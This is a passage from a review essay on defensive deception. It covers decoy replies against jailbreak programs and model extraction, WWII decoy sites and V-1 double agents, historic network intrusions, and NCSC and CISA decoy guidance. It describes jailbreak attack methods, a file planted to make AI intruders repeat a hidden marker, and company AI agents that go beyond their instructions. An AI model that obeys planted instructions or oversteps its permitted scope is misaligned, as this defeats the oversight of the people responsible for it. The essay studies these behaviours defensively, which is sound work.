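The false answers also reach honest customers. In *Black-Box Dissector*'s tests on small photographs, the unprotected model was right 91.56% of the time. One setting of prediction poisoning lowered its accuracy to 89.45%, which means about a quarter more errors. A strong setting of adaptive misinformation lowered it to 85.14%, or about three-quarters more errors than the unprotected model made.

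Accuracy can also understate the harm to customers. A milder setting of prediction poisoning left accuracy at 91.56% because the most likely label stayed the same, but the probabilities were false. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer relies on those probabilities as well as the label.

The owner could withhold the probabilities and return only the top label, but this is secrecy rather than deception, and the attacker would know what he was missing. Poisoned probabilities can mislead him, but only until he tests his copy on images whose correct labels he knows. *How to Steer Your Adversary* describes watermarking as a complementary defence. It helps the owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards, much as a honeytoken reveals a stolen file.

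Soosahabi and Namsani point to an extension of the idea by Cui and colleagues (2026), which uses deception against attackers who copy an AI agent's harness, the software and instructions around the language model. The deception largely preserves the agent's usefulness.

### Fake successes that end a search

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce harmful content despite its safety training. Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a system that acts when the chatbot refuses a request. Another language model receives a short summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. For example, it may write that coded instructions follow and then print a meaningless string of emoji. A further model checks whether the reply looks harmful enough and, if not, sends it back for revision. The attacking program stops searching if it accepts the reply as a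 success.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attack programs on six chatbots, using four collections of harmful requests. In the best case, ProAct cut an attack's success rate from 94% to zero. The average reduction ranged from 61 percentage points for one chatbot to 11 for GPT-5-mini, which had already resisted most attacks. X-Teaming, a program that spreads its attack over a whole conversation, was harder to stop. In one test, its success rate fell only from 79% to 69%.

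They also added ProAct to other defences, which shows what deception adds to ordinary protection. The table gives the average success rates of two strong attack programs against GPT-4.1-mini, calculated from the published results for the four collections.

| Existing protection | Attack success without decoy replies | Attack success with decoy replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 89.3% | 32.5% |
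| Added safety reminder | 56.5% | 22.1% |
| Filter on requests | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| Filter on answers | 30.4% | 18.8% |

Decoy replies alone did about as well as the best filter alone, and the two together did better than either. The filter on answers left fewer successful attacks for deception to prevent, but adding decoy replies still prevented more than a third of those.

These attack programs were all naive attackers. The set-up also favoured the defence because GPT-4.1-mini both judged replies for the attacker and helped to polish the decoys. This may not have mattered much, since a separate GPT-5 judge gave a sample of the decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.8 from GPT-4.1-mini. ProAct also can't help when the chatbot complies with a harmful request and no other filter catches it.

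In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to prolong the attack instead. Their system delays its replies, gives vague answers and then offers more elaborate decoys as a conversation becomes more suspicious. They tested it on 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns with four older chatbots, including GPT-4. Average attack success rates were between 6% and 14%, compared with 11% to 39% for four other defences.

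### How many answers can the attacker check?

Soosahabi and Namsani use a probability model to explain why a decoy can work better than a refusal. In the worst case for the defender, the chatbot would answer every harmful request if nothing stopped it. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the harmful answers, and the attacker's automated judge overlooks 3% of those that get through.

If the filter replaces every answer it catches with a refusal, the judge can easily reject the refusals, so every answer it accepts is a real success. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

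1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.97)^100 = 99%

Now suppose the filter sends decoys instead, and the judge accepts 71% of them. The share of accepted answers that are real is then

(0.05 × 0.97) ÷ (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.71) = 6.7%

The search still finds real successes, but most of what it accepts is fake. If the attacker can check k of the accepted answers himself, his chance of finding a real one is at most 1 − (1 − 0.067)^k. This is 6.7% for one check, 29% for five and 75% for 20, so the protection depends heavily on checks being slow or difficult. Soosahabi and Namsani state this assumption and exclude attackers who can verify every attempt directly and easily.

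The attacker can also use a stricter judge. The 3% and 71% come from a combination of six judges that Soosahabi and Namsani tested. Their strictest combination accepted only 8% of decoys but missed 18% of real successes. With five checks, it raises the limit on the attacker's chance of success from 29% to 88%. Soosahabi and Namsani present this as a trade-off, but it benefits the attacker much more than it harms him. When he misses a success, he only has to make more attempts, which the model treats as unlimited. In practice he might miss more, because the real answers in this test were unusually easy to recognise.

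Soosahabi and Namsani then tested decoys against three attack programs, each with 50 harmful goals and two chatbots. Their decoys open in a cooperative tone, continue with a harmless passage built from the request's words in shuffled order, and end with a follow-up question. The programs obtained 41 real successes in 300 runs when the filter blocked harmful answers, but only one when it sent decoys. With decoys, GPTFuzz typically stopped after six or seven attempts instead of 34 to 38, usually because it had counted a decoy as a success.

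They also tested an informed attacker by warning PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and by making PAIR repeat each apparent success. This attacker had two real successes in 50 runs against decoys and five in 50 against blocking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 successes it reported against decoys, 35 were still fake, so the warning alone wasn't enough for the judge to recognise them.

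### Training a model to fail harmlessly

These systems have to detect an attempt before they can answer it falsely. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead change what the model tends to say when its protection fails. They train it to avoid both harmful answers and decoys, but to prefer a decoy if it must produce one of the two. In one illustration, a decoy answer to a request for malware starts by telling the user to tap the Ctrl key three times.

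Standard automated judges flagged 91% of the training decoys and 93% of the genuinely harmful answers as harmful. A stronger judge, instructed to look for decoys, flagged 36% of the decoys and 78% of the harmful answers. People rated how usable the answers were from 0 to 4, and gave the decoys 1.5 on average and the harmful answers 3.4. So the decoys were much less useful to an attacker, but not all of them were worthless.

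Simko and colleagues added this training to two existing defences on two models and tried two kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate across judges fell in seven of the eight combinations and rose from 47% to 55% in the other. The training didn't consistently help against an attacker who had examples of usable harmful answers and optimised directly for more of them. The models lost at most about 1.5 percentage points on ordinary benchmarks.

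*Strategic Deflection* (2025) uses similar training against attackers who can interfere with how a model picks each word. Such an attacker can override a refusal, so the model learns to give a harmless answer that appears to comply.

Simko and colleagues warn that encouraging a model to give answers that fool judges could create new ways to attack it, or cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. This is partly why they still penalise decoys during training.

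### Honest users and outside checks

When a filter wrongly catches an honest request, a decoy does more damage than a refusal. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a convincing false answer might lead her to harm a patient.

Most decoys could go to honest users even if the filter is accurate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000. About 91% of the decoys would then go to honest users.

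The experiments provide little evidence about how false answers affect honest users. ProAct did not change scores on an instruction-following test, but that test consists of ordinary tasks that a chatbot has little reason to refuse. Li and colleagues report no effect on harmless queries in 100 conversations, but these were based on tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, which are also easy to distinguish from attacks. A better test would use honest questions about drugs, weapons or computer security. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on honest users, and say that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary in chatbots. They suggest using decoys after repeated malicious requests, which should spare most people who ask a single awkward question.

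Attackers can also check some answers outside the conversation. Someone who extracts a password can try it, and someone who asks for a program can run it. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical are harder to verify because the attacker may need materials, a laboratory and several weeks. Decoy replies should protect best against requests like these, provided the attacker can't recognise the answer as nonsense by reading it. Panfilov and colleagues (2026), cited by Simko and colleagues, found that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity could recognise deceptive answers that fooled judges, though this requires access to the model itself.

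## Case reports from wars and computer intrusions

In most of the experiments, researchers could compare attackers who faced deception with attackers who did not. Wars and real intrusions rarely allow this comparison. A case report can show that a real adversary, with much to lose, believed a false picture and acted on it, but not how often deception works, because defenders are more likely to publish their successes than their failures. Readers can judge each case by asking what the attacker could observe, what false picture the defender gave him, what he did next, and how anyone knows that the deception caused it.

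### Dummy airfields

In October 1939, the British Air Ministry set up a secret department under Colonel John Turner to build decoys for air force stations. *Decoy and Deception*, a draft history by the Air Historical Branch, describes what the department built and was meant to preserve its methods for future wars.

German crews and cameras could see buildings, aircraft and traffic by day. Turner couldn't imitate a full air station, so his daytime decoys, called K sites, copied the small satellite airfields that had few buildings and often stood empty. Each had a cleared field, a road and some dummy aircraft, two to six miles from the station it protected. K sites drew 30 attacks in 1940 and six in the first half of 1941. But nothing moved on them, and the real satellite airfields were growing into full stations that looked different. In October 1941, the British shot down a reconnaissance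 aircraft and found a map on board that marked half of the remaining K sites as decoys. The department soon closed nearly all of them.

The night decoys, called Q sites, only had to imitate an airfield's lights. A row of lamps represented the runway, and a man in a shelter swung a headlamp around to look like a taxiing aircraft. When bombers approached, he switched it off before they were close enough to see what it was, and the crew put out the red obstruction lights but left the runway lit, as if the station had been warned and was slowly blacking out. Crews lit the sites for 14 to 20 hours a week, partly because lights that came on only when bombers approached would look suspicious. British pilots often noticed this mistake in German decoys.

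The Air Historical Branch gives running totals of recorded night attacks, from which the figures for each period follow:

| Period | Attacks on air force stations | Attacks on Q sites | Q sites' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 90 | 174 | 66% |
| January to June 1941 | 214 | 148 | 41% |
| July to December 1941 | 56 | 37 | 40% |
| January 1942 to May 1944 | 74 | 84 | 53% |
| Total | 434 | 443 | 51% |

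There were at most 170 Q sites and just over 500 stations, so the average Q site drew about three times as many attacks as the average station. This looks more like attraction than dilution, which makes sense because the decoys showed lights while the real stations tried to stay dark. Some of the difference is probably due to location, since most Q sites were in the east and south, where German bombers were most active.

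The attack counts can't show how many attacks Q sites spared the stations, and it would be wrong to assume half. The Air Historical Branch warns that many of the crews that bombed the decoys had orders to attack towns, but were lost or reluctant to face a well-defended target. Without the decoys, some of these crews might have bombed a real airfield, and others would have dropped their bombs on a village or an empty field.

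The history also records failures, perhaps because it was written for people who might have to build decoys themselves. Crews lit only five of about 15 small dummy fires built to protect air force stations, and two drew an attack. Nine oil companies' decoys were reportedly ready by June 1941, but few ever worked properly. But four dummy aircraft factories drew 23 attacks, far more than their builders had expected.

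### Starfish fires

On the night of 14 November 1940, about 450 German aircraft bombed Coventry. Specialist crews used radio beams to find the city and started fires that guided the crews behind them. Within an hour, the fires in the city centre were visible for many miles, according to *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* (Collier, 1957), a chapter of the British official history. Dummy lights would be useless against crews who could see a city in flames, so Turner's department began to build dummy fires large enough to look like a burning town.

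These sites, code-named Starfish, burned wood, paraffin and diesel oil in separate groups so that the flames and smoke varied. Each fire used about 30 tons of fuel and lasted four hours. The crew lit it electrically from a shelter about 800 yards away. The department had 18 sites by the end of December 1940 and 108 by March 1941.

There is good evidence of why the decoy sites fooled German crews. *Multi-disciplinary site investigations of WW2 allied aerial bombing decoy sites* (Wisniewski, Pringle and colleagues, 2025) reports that captured airmen described orders to add incendiary bombs to any fire they saw. The crews were using fires to find their target in the dark, so defenders could mislead them by lighting one in the wrong place.

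Collier reports that crews lit four decoy fires in February 1941, and that fires twice drew bombs meant for other targets. In March they lit 17, and 16 had some success. Two of these, at Cardiff and Bristol, together drew more than 170 high-explosive bombs. The Air Historical Branch considered the site at Sinah Common, near Portsmouth, the most successful. Pen & Sword, the publisher of a book on the decoys, says only eight bombs hit Portsmouth in a raid by 144 aircraft. It dates the raid to 17 April 1941, but the Air Historical Branch dates it to 27 April.

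Such figures depend on knowing where bombs fell and where crews meant to drop them. British officials began a detailed census of bombs in September 1940, but it was short of staff and at first covered only a few cities. German records list the targets that crews believed, sometimes wrongly, they had hit. On 8 May 1941, for example, crews sent to Derby bombed Nottingham by mistake, while crews sent to Nottingham bombed open country to the east of it. Bombs could therefore land in fields even without a decoy. The British also interfered with the German radio beams and used the decoy fires to reinforce this, so the two effects are hard to separate.

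Wisniewski and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Colin Dobinson that decoys of all kinds diverted 5% of the German bombing effort. According to Air Ministry figures from 1950, which they also cite, the Q sites drew 521 attacks and about 900 tonnes of bombs, and the K sites drew 47 attacks and 117 tonnes. The 47 presumably include 11 attacks on dummy aircraft that the department had parked on real airfields while the squadrons based there were away. For the Starfish sites, Dobinson gives 968 tons, based on what he considers conservative estimates by Turner, who had run the programme.

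The 5% could overstate deflection, because some of the bombs that fell on decoys would have missed their targets anyway. But gaps in the record of attacks on decoys would make the figure too low. It also probably understates what a complete system could have done, since most of the heavy raids came before the department had finished building it. For comparison, the tonnage dropped on London in major raids over eight months was about 18,000, according to German reports.

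Tactical and Technical Trends' *German Decoy Targets*, a wartime intelligence report, describes a German decoy, about 20 miles from an industrial town, that received most of an Allied attack. Photographs from eight aircraft showed their bombs hitting it. Another decoy drew four night attacks, which largely destroyed it, even though analysts had already identified it from photographs. Crews flying at night can therefore behave like attackers who don't know about a decoy, even when their own force has identified it.

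### Shifting the aim of the flying bombs

In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London from northern France. A V-1 had no pilot and dived after flying a set distance on a set course, so the Germans needed to know where the bombs were landing to correct the range. They relied partly on spies in Britain, all of whom the British had captured or turned.

The Germans could check some of what these agents told them, because everyone would soon hear about a hit on a famous building and some V-1s carried radio transmitters that revealed where they came down. *Doodlebug Summer* (telescoper, 2014) explains that the double agent Garbo therefore reported real impacts, but only those north-west of London. The bombs came from the south-east, so these had flown too far.

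Suppose five bombs land 6, 4 and 2 km short of the target and 1 and 3 km beyond it. On average they fall 1.6 km short. An agent who accurately reports only the last two gives the impression that the bombs land 2 km too far on average. If the Germans respond by shortening the range by 2 km, the bombs will fall 3.6 km short on average.

Another method combined two true facts into a false report. Brader, summarising the memoir of the British scientist R. V. Jones, says that agents reported the place where one bomb had landed with the time when another had. The Germans knew their launch times, so they could match the reported time to a particular bomb. If that bomb had fallen short, but the agent gave a place to the north-west, they would conclude that it had flown too far. Anyone who checked the reported place would find real damage.

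The best evidence that the Germans believed the agents is that they trusted the agents' reports over their own instruments. In *Most Secret War* (1978), Jones describes German records showing that the radio transmitters had correctly indicated that the bombs were falling short. The agents' reports contradicted this, and the Germans considered the agents so reliable that they blamed the transmitters. The agents had earned this trust through years of mostly accurate reports, and few defenders of a computer network have a comparable record.

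It is harder to know how many lives the deception saved. The bombs tended to fall short before it began, so its main effect may have been to keep the Germans from correcting their aim, and nobody knows how large or accurate that correction would have been. Forces War Records credits the deception with moving the bombardment away from central London and saving many people. The average point of impact was still within 3.5 km of the centre of the County of London, and V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, according to *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*.

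### When deflected attacks hit other people

The false reports protected central London by making bombs more likely to fall on the southern suburbs around Croydon. The Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, objected and asked, "Who are we to play God?", according to Flying Bombs and Rockets, a private researcher's website. Military advisers replied that a bomb would kill far more people in the crowded centre than in the suburbs, and the government went ahead.

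The advisers' argument is about expected loss. If, to use invented numbers, a bomb kills an average of three people in the centre and two in the suburbs, shifting 1,000 bombs to the suburbs saves 1,000 lives overall. But 2,000 people still die in the suburbs, and most of them would have lived if the government had done nothing. Morrison objected to the government choosing these victims, and a better estimate of the totals would not answer that objection.

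In the government's defence, the Germans were going to bomb London anyway, and people in the centre had as much right to protection as people in the suburbs. Doing nothing would also have been a choice about who would die. But the government could not ask the people in greater danger to agree to the plan, or tell them to move away, because any warning might have revealed it to the Germans. Keeping quiet about the enemy's errors also seems easier to justify than sending false reports to increase them, even if both lead to the same deaths.

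The decoy sites raised a milder form of this problem. Some station commanders were reluctant to use their Q sites because the lights might bring bombers into the area, and some oil company managers had similar fears. Turner's department could reduce the danger by building decoys in open country, but there was no similar option for bombs aimed at a city of millions. On a computer network, an isolated honeypot can usually absorb an attack without harming anyone else, but a defender who scares an intruder away may send him to another company.

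### Stoll's invented files

In August 1986, an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Clifford Stoll, in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), describes how the laboratory let him continue for nearly a year while it printed out everything he typed and tried to trace him.

The trace led to Germany, where telephone technicians had to follow the call through old switching equipment by hand. The intruder usually disconnected before they could finish. Stoll knew from the printouts that the intruder searched for military terms, so in January 1987 he and his colleagues wrote a large set of files about an imaginary computer network for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. The intruder found the files and stayed connected for more than an hour, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace.

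The files also invited readers to write to the laboratory for more documents. About three months later, a letter from Pittsburgh asked for some of them. Since the documents existed only in the invented files, the request was strong evidence that the intruder had passed on what he had read. Bait of this kind was later named a honeytoken.

The evidence that the deception worked is unusually good because the printouts show the intruder reading the files while the technicians traced the call. The files are the most likely reason he stayed online long enough for the trace, since his sessions in the preceding months had been shorter, though he might have stayed that long on some other day anyway.

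However, the deception did little to protect other people's computers. While the laboratory watched, the intruder used its machines to try to enter about 450 other computers and got into more than 30. Stoll warned some of the owners. Locking the intruder out at the start would have stopped him from reaching those computers through the laboratory, but he might have found another route where nobody was watching him.

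### Cheswick and "Berferd"

In January 1991, an intruder tried to use a well-known flaw in a mail program to steal the password file from a computer that connected AT&T's Bell Laboratories to the internet. Bill Cheswick, who ran the computer, had already removed the flaw. As he describes in *An Evening with Berferd* (1992), he sent back a fake password file and waited to see what the intruder would do.

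The intruder, whom Cheswick called Berferd, returned later that month and sent commands through the supposed flaw. Cheswick made up the replies himself. He had to decide what kind of machine he was pretending to run and stick to it. He chose a badly managed and very slow one, which gave him time to write the replies. At one point Berferd tried to delete every file on the machine. Cheswick and his colleagues later built a "jail", a closed-off part of a real computer where Berferd could log in and they could watch him. They traced him to the Netherlands, which had no law against such break-ins at the time.

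Here, hardening had already stopped the original attack. The deception let Cheswick study Berferd's methods over several months, but it took up a lot of time, and it isn't clear that it prevented any harm. Berferd's persistence doesn't prove that he always believed what he saw, because he risked little by continuing and might have carried on despite some doubts.

### The Macron campaign

Before the French presidential election of 2017, hackers sent Emmanuel Macron's campaign staff emails with links to fake login pages. Anyone who entered a password there gave the hackers access to their email. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Macron's team thwarted the hackers with one simple trick* (2017), the campaign's digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, said his team flooded these pages with false login details.

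emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* (2017) quotes a later interview in which Mahjoubi also claimed that the team had created large numbers of fake accounts containing false documents. The hackers would then have to find out which accounts were real. He did not claim to have stopped them. "We just slowed them down," he said, adding that even one lost minute would be worthwhile.

The campaign is the only source for all of this. The hackers have not described what they saw or how long they spent checking it, and nobody knows when they would have published without the deception. The hackers still obtained a great deal of real material. On 5 May, two days before the final vote, they released 15 gigabytes of data, including 21,075 emails, according to Atlantic Council/IRSEM's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*.

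The leak contained some apparent fakes, but this does little to confirm Mahjoubi's account. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* describes a mixture of ordinary emails and forgeries, including papers that supposedly showed offshore bank accounts. Macron's opponents had an obvious reason to forge those papers. To confirm that the hackers stole planted documents, the campaign would need to match a leaked document to one it could prove it had planted beforehand.

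False documents could also have helped the campaign after the theft, by making voters doubt everything in the leak. International Business Times' *Did Emmanuel Macron outsmart Russian hackers by planting fake information?* reports that the campaign quickly said many of the documents were fake. But this kind of doubt affects the public as well as the hackers, and a politician could make the same claim to dismiss a genuine document that voters ought to know about.

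## Trials and use in working networks

A trial across many organisations could give a better estimate of how often deception works than a case report can. In 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out to collect evidence about deception on a national scale. It published its first lessons in December 2025.

### The NCSC's trials

When the project began, Greenberg reported that the NCSC had invited organisations to contribute evidence of how they used deception and how well it worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists the project's targets as at least 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 simple ones inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens.

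The lessons the NCSC published in 2025 come from 121 organisations, 14 companies that sell deception tools and 10 product trials. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* says the trials ran in settings from cloud services to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The NCSC wanted to know whether deception helps defenders see what is happening on their networks and hunt for intruders, and whether it changes how attackers behave.

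Most of the organisations thought deception could offer real value, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack, but the trials produced little evidence to test that opinion. The NCSC found a lack of outcome-based metrics, such as how many intrusions the decoys revealed or how much harm they prevented. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a count of intruders caught or a comparison with similar networks that had no decoys. The trials therefore can't be used to estimate how much deception lowers expected loss.

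Companies that took part have described the results more strongly. In *Beyond the Perimeter*, the security company Horizon3 calls the trials "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The NCSC is certainly more impartial than a company selling products, but it mostly confirmed the view that deception is worth trying.

Its practical findings are more useful. One is that decoys can give defenders some visibility in old or unusual systems. Ordinary monitoring software has to run on the machine it watches, and a 20-year-old pump controller may not support it. A decoy can sit next to the controller without changing it. But the decoy reveals only intruders who touch it, and it doesn't show what they do to the pump.

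The NCSC also warned that a badly configured decoy may fail to detect anything, give its owner a false sense of security or help an attacker get in. For example, an administrator might create a fake account as bait and accidentally give it real permissions. Decoys also need regular attention because the network around them changes. If a company replaces all its Windows servers, a decoy that still imitates one of the old machines will stand out.

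### Should a defender say he uses decoys?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 90% of the organisations prefer not to advertise that they use deception, while ITPro says that only 10% announce it. The NCSC suggests that this secrecy may be a missed opportunity, since attackers who believe deception is in use seem to become less confident. It appears to base this on earlier research rather than measurements from the trials.

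Experiments with human attackers suggest that a company could probably admit to having decoys without losing much, as long as it keeps the product and the decoys' locations secret. In the Tularosa Study, a vague but true warning did not noticeably help the attackers. In the earlier pilot, however, the red team learned to avoid the alarms once it had the product's manual.

If a few companies announce their decoys, some attackers will choose other companies instead, so the best policy for one company may not be best for the country. If attackers know that decoys are common but not who has them, they have to be careful everywhere, which also protects companies without any. The NCSC wants to make the whole UK harder to attack, so it has a reason to publicise how many decoys there are even if their owners stay quiet.

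### What CISA recommends

CISA published a 22-page guide, *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, on 16 September 2026. It is the agency's first on the subject, according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). The guide is voluntary and grew out of discussions with CISA's own penetration testers and the staff who hunt for intruders.

The guide covers decoys inside an organisation's network, not honeypots on the open internet. It assumes that intruders will sometimes get in, and deals mainly with those who use stolen passwords and the network's own administrative tools. Ordinary monitoring has trouble telling such an intruder from an employee.

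CISA takes its three goals from Engage, MITRE's framework for planning deception. The guide does not take all of them equally far:

| Goal | What the defender tries to do | What the guide offers |
|---|---|---|
| Expose | Detect intruders | Practical steps and worked examples |
| Affect | Divert, mislead or delay them | A description of the aim |
| Elicit | Study them in a controlled environment | A later step for experienced teams |

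*CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that only the first row comes with practical instructions. The four advantages listed in *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) have the same emphasis. They are detecting intruders, learning from their attempts, deciding where to spend on defence and shortening the time to detection, and they do not include deflection. The guide describes diverting attackers and misleading their reconnaissance under "Affect", and says this makes attacks more expensive, but it gives no figure for how many attacks a decoy might draw away from real targets.

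CISA recommends starting with honeytokens, which it rates as low in complexity, compared with medium to high for honeypots. Its main example is a fake spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive that the organisation already monitors. Other examples include a fake administrator's password and decoy folders on executives' computers. Zorz also mentions an alarm that goes off when someone runs PowerShell on a computer whose user has no need for it. Like a decoy, this alarm works because honest users almost never set it off, so defenders can sometimes get that benefit without deceiving anyone.

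According to the guide, each decoy should reflect what likely attackers do, sit where legitimate users rarely go, and connect to the organisation's existing monitoring. Someone must also know how to respond to an alarm. Tracebit, which sells decoys, reports in *CISA's new decoy guidance* that CISA wants organisations to establish basic detection first. Elicit needs much more, including isolated equipment, good records and staff who can handle the legal risks.

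CISA suggests using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, to decide where to put decoys. The defender marks which methods his existing alarms would catch and puts decoys where the gaps are widest. CISA's guide works through this for a medium-sized water company, which then tests its decoys with simulated attacks. These tests can show whether the alarms work in that network, but the guide's case for decoys rests mostly on reasoning and the experience of CISA's staff.

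### Results from companies

Some companies have published results from real networks, though most of these companies sell security products. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Mascellino about intruders who were exploiting a flaw in marimo, a programming tool. Her team put a file in a vulnerable system. The file instructed any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker, and every AI-driven intruder the team tracked repeated it. A human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and carried on.

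This result contrasts with the AgentSnare experiment, in which newer models ignored injected instructions. But Morin didn't say how many intruders there were, so "every" could mean only a few. If Sysdig identified AI-driven intruders mainly by the marker, it would not have counted agents that ignored the instruction, and the success rate would be 100% by definition. Even an agent that repeats a marker may go on to steal the data, and Morin warned that distracting an intruder does not contain it.

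Tracebit says that one of its customers, Cresta, told a hired red team that Tracebit's decoys were on the network. Cresta then reported that the team had doubled the length of its engagement.

The test may have run longer because the testers had to work more slowly and carefully, because they found the exercise interesting, or because the two companies agreed on a more thorough test. Tracebit does not say what the testers managed to steal or what happened on a similar network without the warning.

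A few field tests have been very small. FDD describes a project in June 2021 that tried decoys for one week at a small non-profit organisation, with the stated aim of confirming that they were useful. A week is long enough to find out whether ordinary staff can install decoys and whether the alarms reach the right person, but much too short to find out whether decoys stop intruders. If an intruder is active on one day in a thousand, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of seeing one in a given week is about 0.7%.

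### Why many companies do without deception

The NCSC says deception is not widely used, even though honeypots are decades old. Zeltser (2026), a long-standing supporter of deception who has watched several waves of products come and go, suggests a reason in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*. He has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires deception, so it competes for time and money with measures that companies must take.

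The analysts he cites give two main reasons for the lack of enthusiasm. One is upkeep. Josh Zelonis of the research company Forrester said in 2018 that customers saw deception as "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". A year later, Augusto Barros of Gartner, another research company, advised buyers to check vendors' claims about the hours needed to maintain their decoys. Vetterl and Clayton found that neglect is common among honeypots on the open internet.

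The other reason is that basic security measures come first. Mike Privette, who writes about the security industry, warned in 2021 that deception won't help a company that is bad at the basics. A company that doesn't know which machines it owns will struggle to place a believable fake one among them, and one that ignores its existing alarms will probably ignore new ones too.

Deception companies have also had trouble surviving on their own. Larger companies bought four of the five vendors Privette had listed as the best to consider. Zscaler agreed to buy Smokescreen in 2021, and in 2022 Commvault bought TrapX, SentinelOne bought Attivo and Proofpoint bought Illusive. David Holmes of Forrester concluded that deception had never reached "escape velocity on its own".

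That is good evidence that few customers wanted a separate deception product, but much weaker evidence about whether deception works. Buyers may have wanted the technology because it was useful alongside their own products, and Zeltser notes that some tools for managing accounts and protecting data now include decoys. Including them may have weakened the argument about upkeep, since a company can switch them on in software it already runs.

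Assured Intelligence (2024) quotes a more fundamental objection from Dimitri Chichlo, the security chief of BforeAI, who thought it would be more interesting to invest in technology that disrupts attacks before they reach their target. But Chichlo also works for a security company, and the objection holds only if such technology catches nearly everything. CISA argues for decoys because some attacks get through.

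### How much upkeep is worth paying for

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why supporters and sceptics can both be right. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year and a breach would cost $400,000 on average, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. Suppose also that in 30% of breaches the intruder touches a honeytoken before doing any damage, and the company stops the intruder in half of those. The honeytokens then prevent 15% of the expected loss, or $3,000 a year.

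If staff time costs $50 an hour, the tokens are worth up to 60 hours of work a year. A few fake keys and files should need far less. But an elaborate honeypot that takes half a day each week would cost more than $10,000 a year and would have to prevent at least half of all breaches to pay for itself.

Suppose 60 hours of extra patching would lower the chance of a breach from 5% to 4%, which saves $4,000. A company with only 60 hours to spare should do the patching. After that, the honeytokens would still save 15% of the remaining $16,000, or $2,400 a year, so they would be worth adding next if they took less than 48 hours. Which measure should come first depends on these figures, which hardly any field study has measured.

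The cheapest decoys cost almost nothing. Chris Butera, who heads CISA's cybersecurity division, told Starks that organisations can create honeytokens themselves, and the guide suggests running them with security tools the organisation already owns. Zeltser's practical guide to planting honeytokens gives the example of a fake Amazon cloud key in a file named like an old backup of the real login details. Such a file needs little maintenance because an old backup isn't supposed to change.

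Larger decoys still take more work. Tracebit argues that AI can now help keep decoys plausible as a network changes. This seems likely, because much of the work is inventing suitable names and contents, but Tracebit sells decoys and gives no figures for the hours saved.

### Does faster attack make early warning more valuable?

Interest in decoys has revived mainly because AI finds software flaws faster than most companies can patch them. Zeltser therefore expects more intruders to come in through unpatched flaws. A decoy can reveal these intruders however they got in, which is a strong argument for using decoys in addition to hardening.

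It is less clear that deception helps against fast attackers. Zeltser cites an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did most of the work and at times sent several requests per second. Suppose a security team takes an hour to respond after an intruder touches a decoy. The team would be in time to stop a human who needs four hours from that point to find and copy a database, but too late to stop an AI agent that needs only ten minutes.

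Faster attacks make early warning more valuable only if the response also speeds up. Gartner warned in 2025 that detection and response would no longer be enough against attackers with AI, and recommended measures that work without waiting for people, including advanced deception. The automatic lockout in *Optional Traps* is a simple example of such a measure, although in one test it also locked out an honest agent.

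Decoys that waste an attacker's effort don't depend on a quick response in the same way. The US Army is working on decoys run by AI agents to make AI-driven attackers spend their computing budget on less important parts of the network, but there are no results yet. An attacker with a stolen account or a cheap model may not care much about the computing cost.

Companies' own AI agents are another reason for the new interest. Some go beyond their instructions without any attacker being involved, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called honeypots a promising and underused way to detect this. When a decoy is used this way, an alert set off by a company's own agent is not a false alarm, because the defender wants to know that the agent went somewhere it shouldn't have. But the defender then has to work out whether the alert was set off by an intruder or by an agent that went beyond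 its instructions.

Zeltser describes a way to distinguish an intruder from a company's own AI agent. The defender adds a fake server to the list of outside tools in the agent's settings and configures the agent never to connect to it. An intruder who reads the settings and tries the server sets off an alarm, but the company's agent should not.

### Who gets counted

Field results come from an unusual group of organisations. The NCSC's participants volunteered because they were interested in deception, and vendors choose which customers to write about. A company that abandoned decoys after getting only false alarms is unlikely to appear in either set of results.

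The intruders in the data are a selected group too, because a decoy records only those who touch it. Suppose 100 intruders enter networks with decoys. The decoys detect 30 of them after an hour, and the owners find the other 70 after 60 days. A vendor could truthfully report that its decoys detect intruders within an hour, but the average time to detection across all 100 is 42 days.

Decoys that work can increase the average time to detection. Suppose a company finds ten intruders a year, after five days on average. It then installs decoys, which also reveal five intruders who had been hiding for 100 days each. The average rises to about 37 days, although the company is now much safer. The NCSC hopes deception can find hidden intruders, so a simple average would be a poor way to judge its trials. This is partly why outcome-based metrics are hard to design.

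### What would have happened without the decoys

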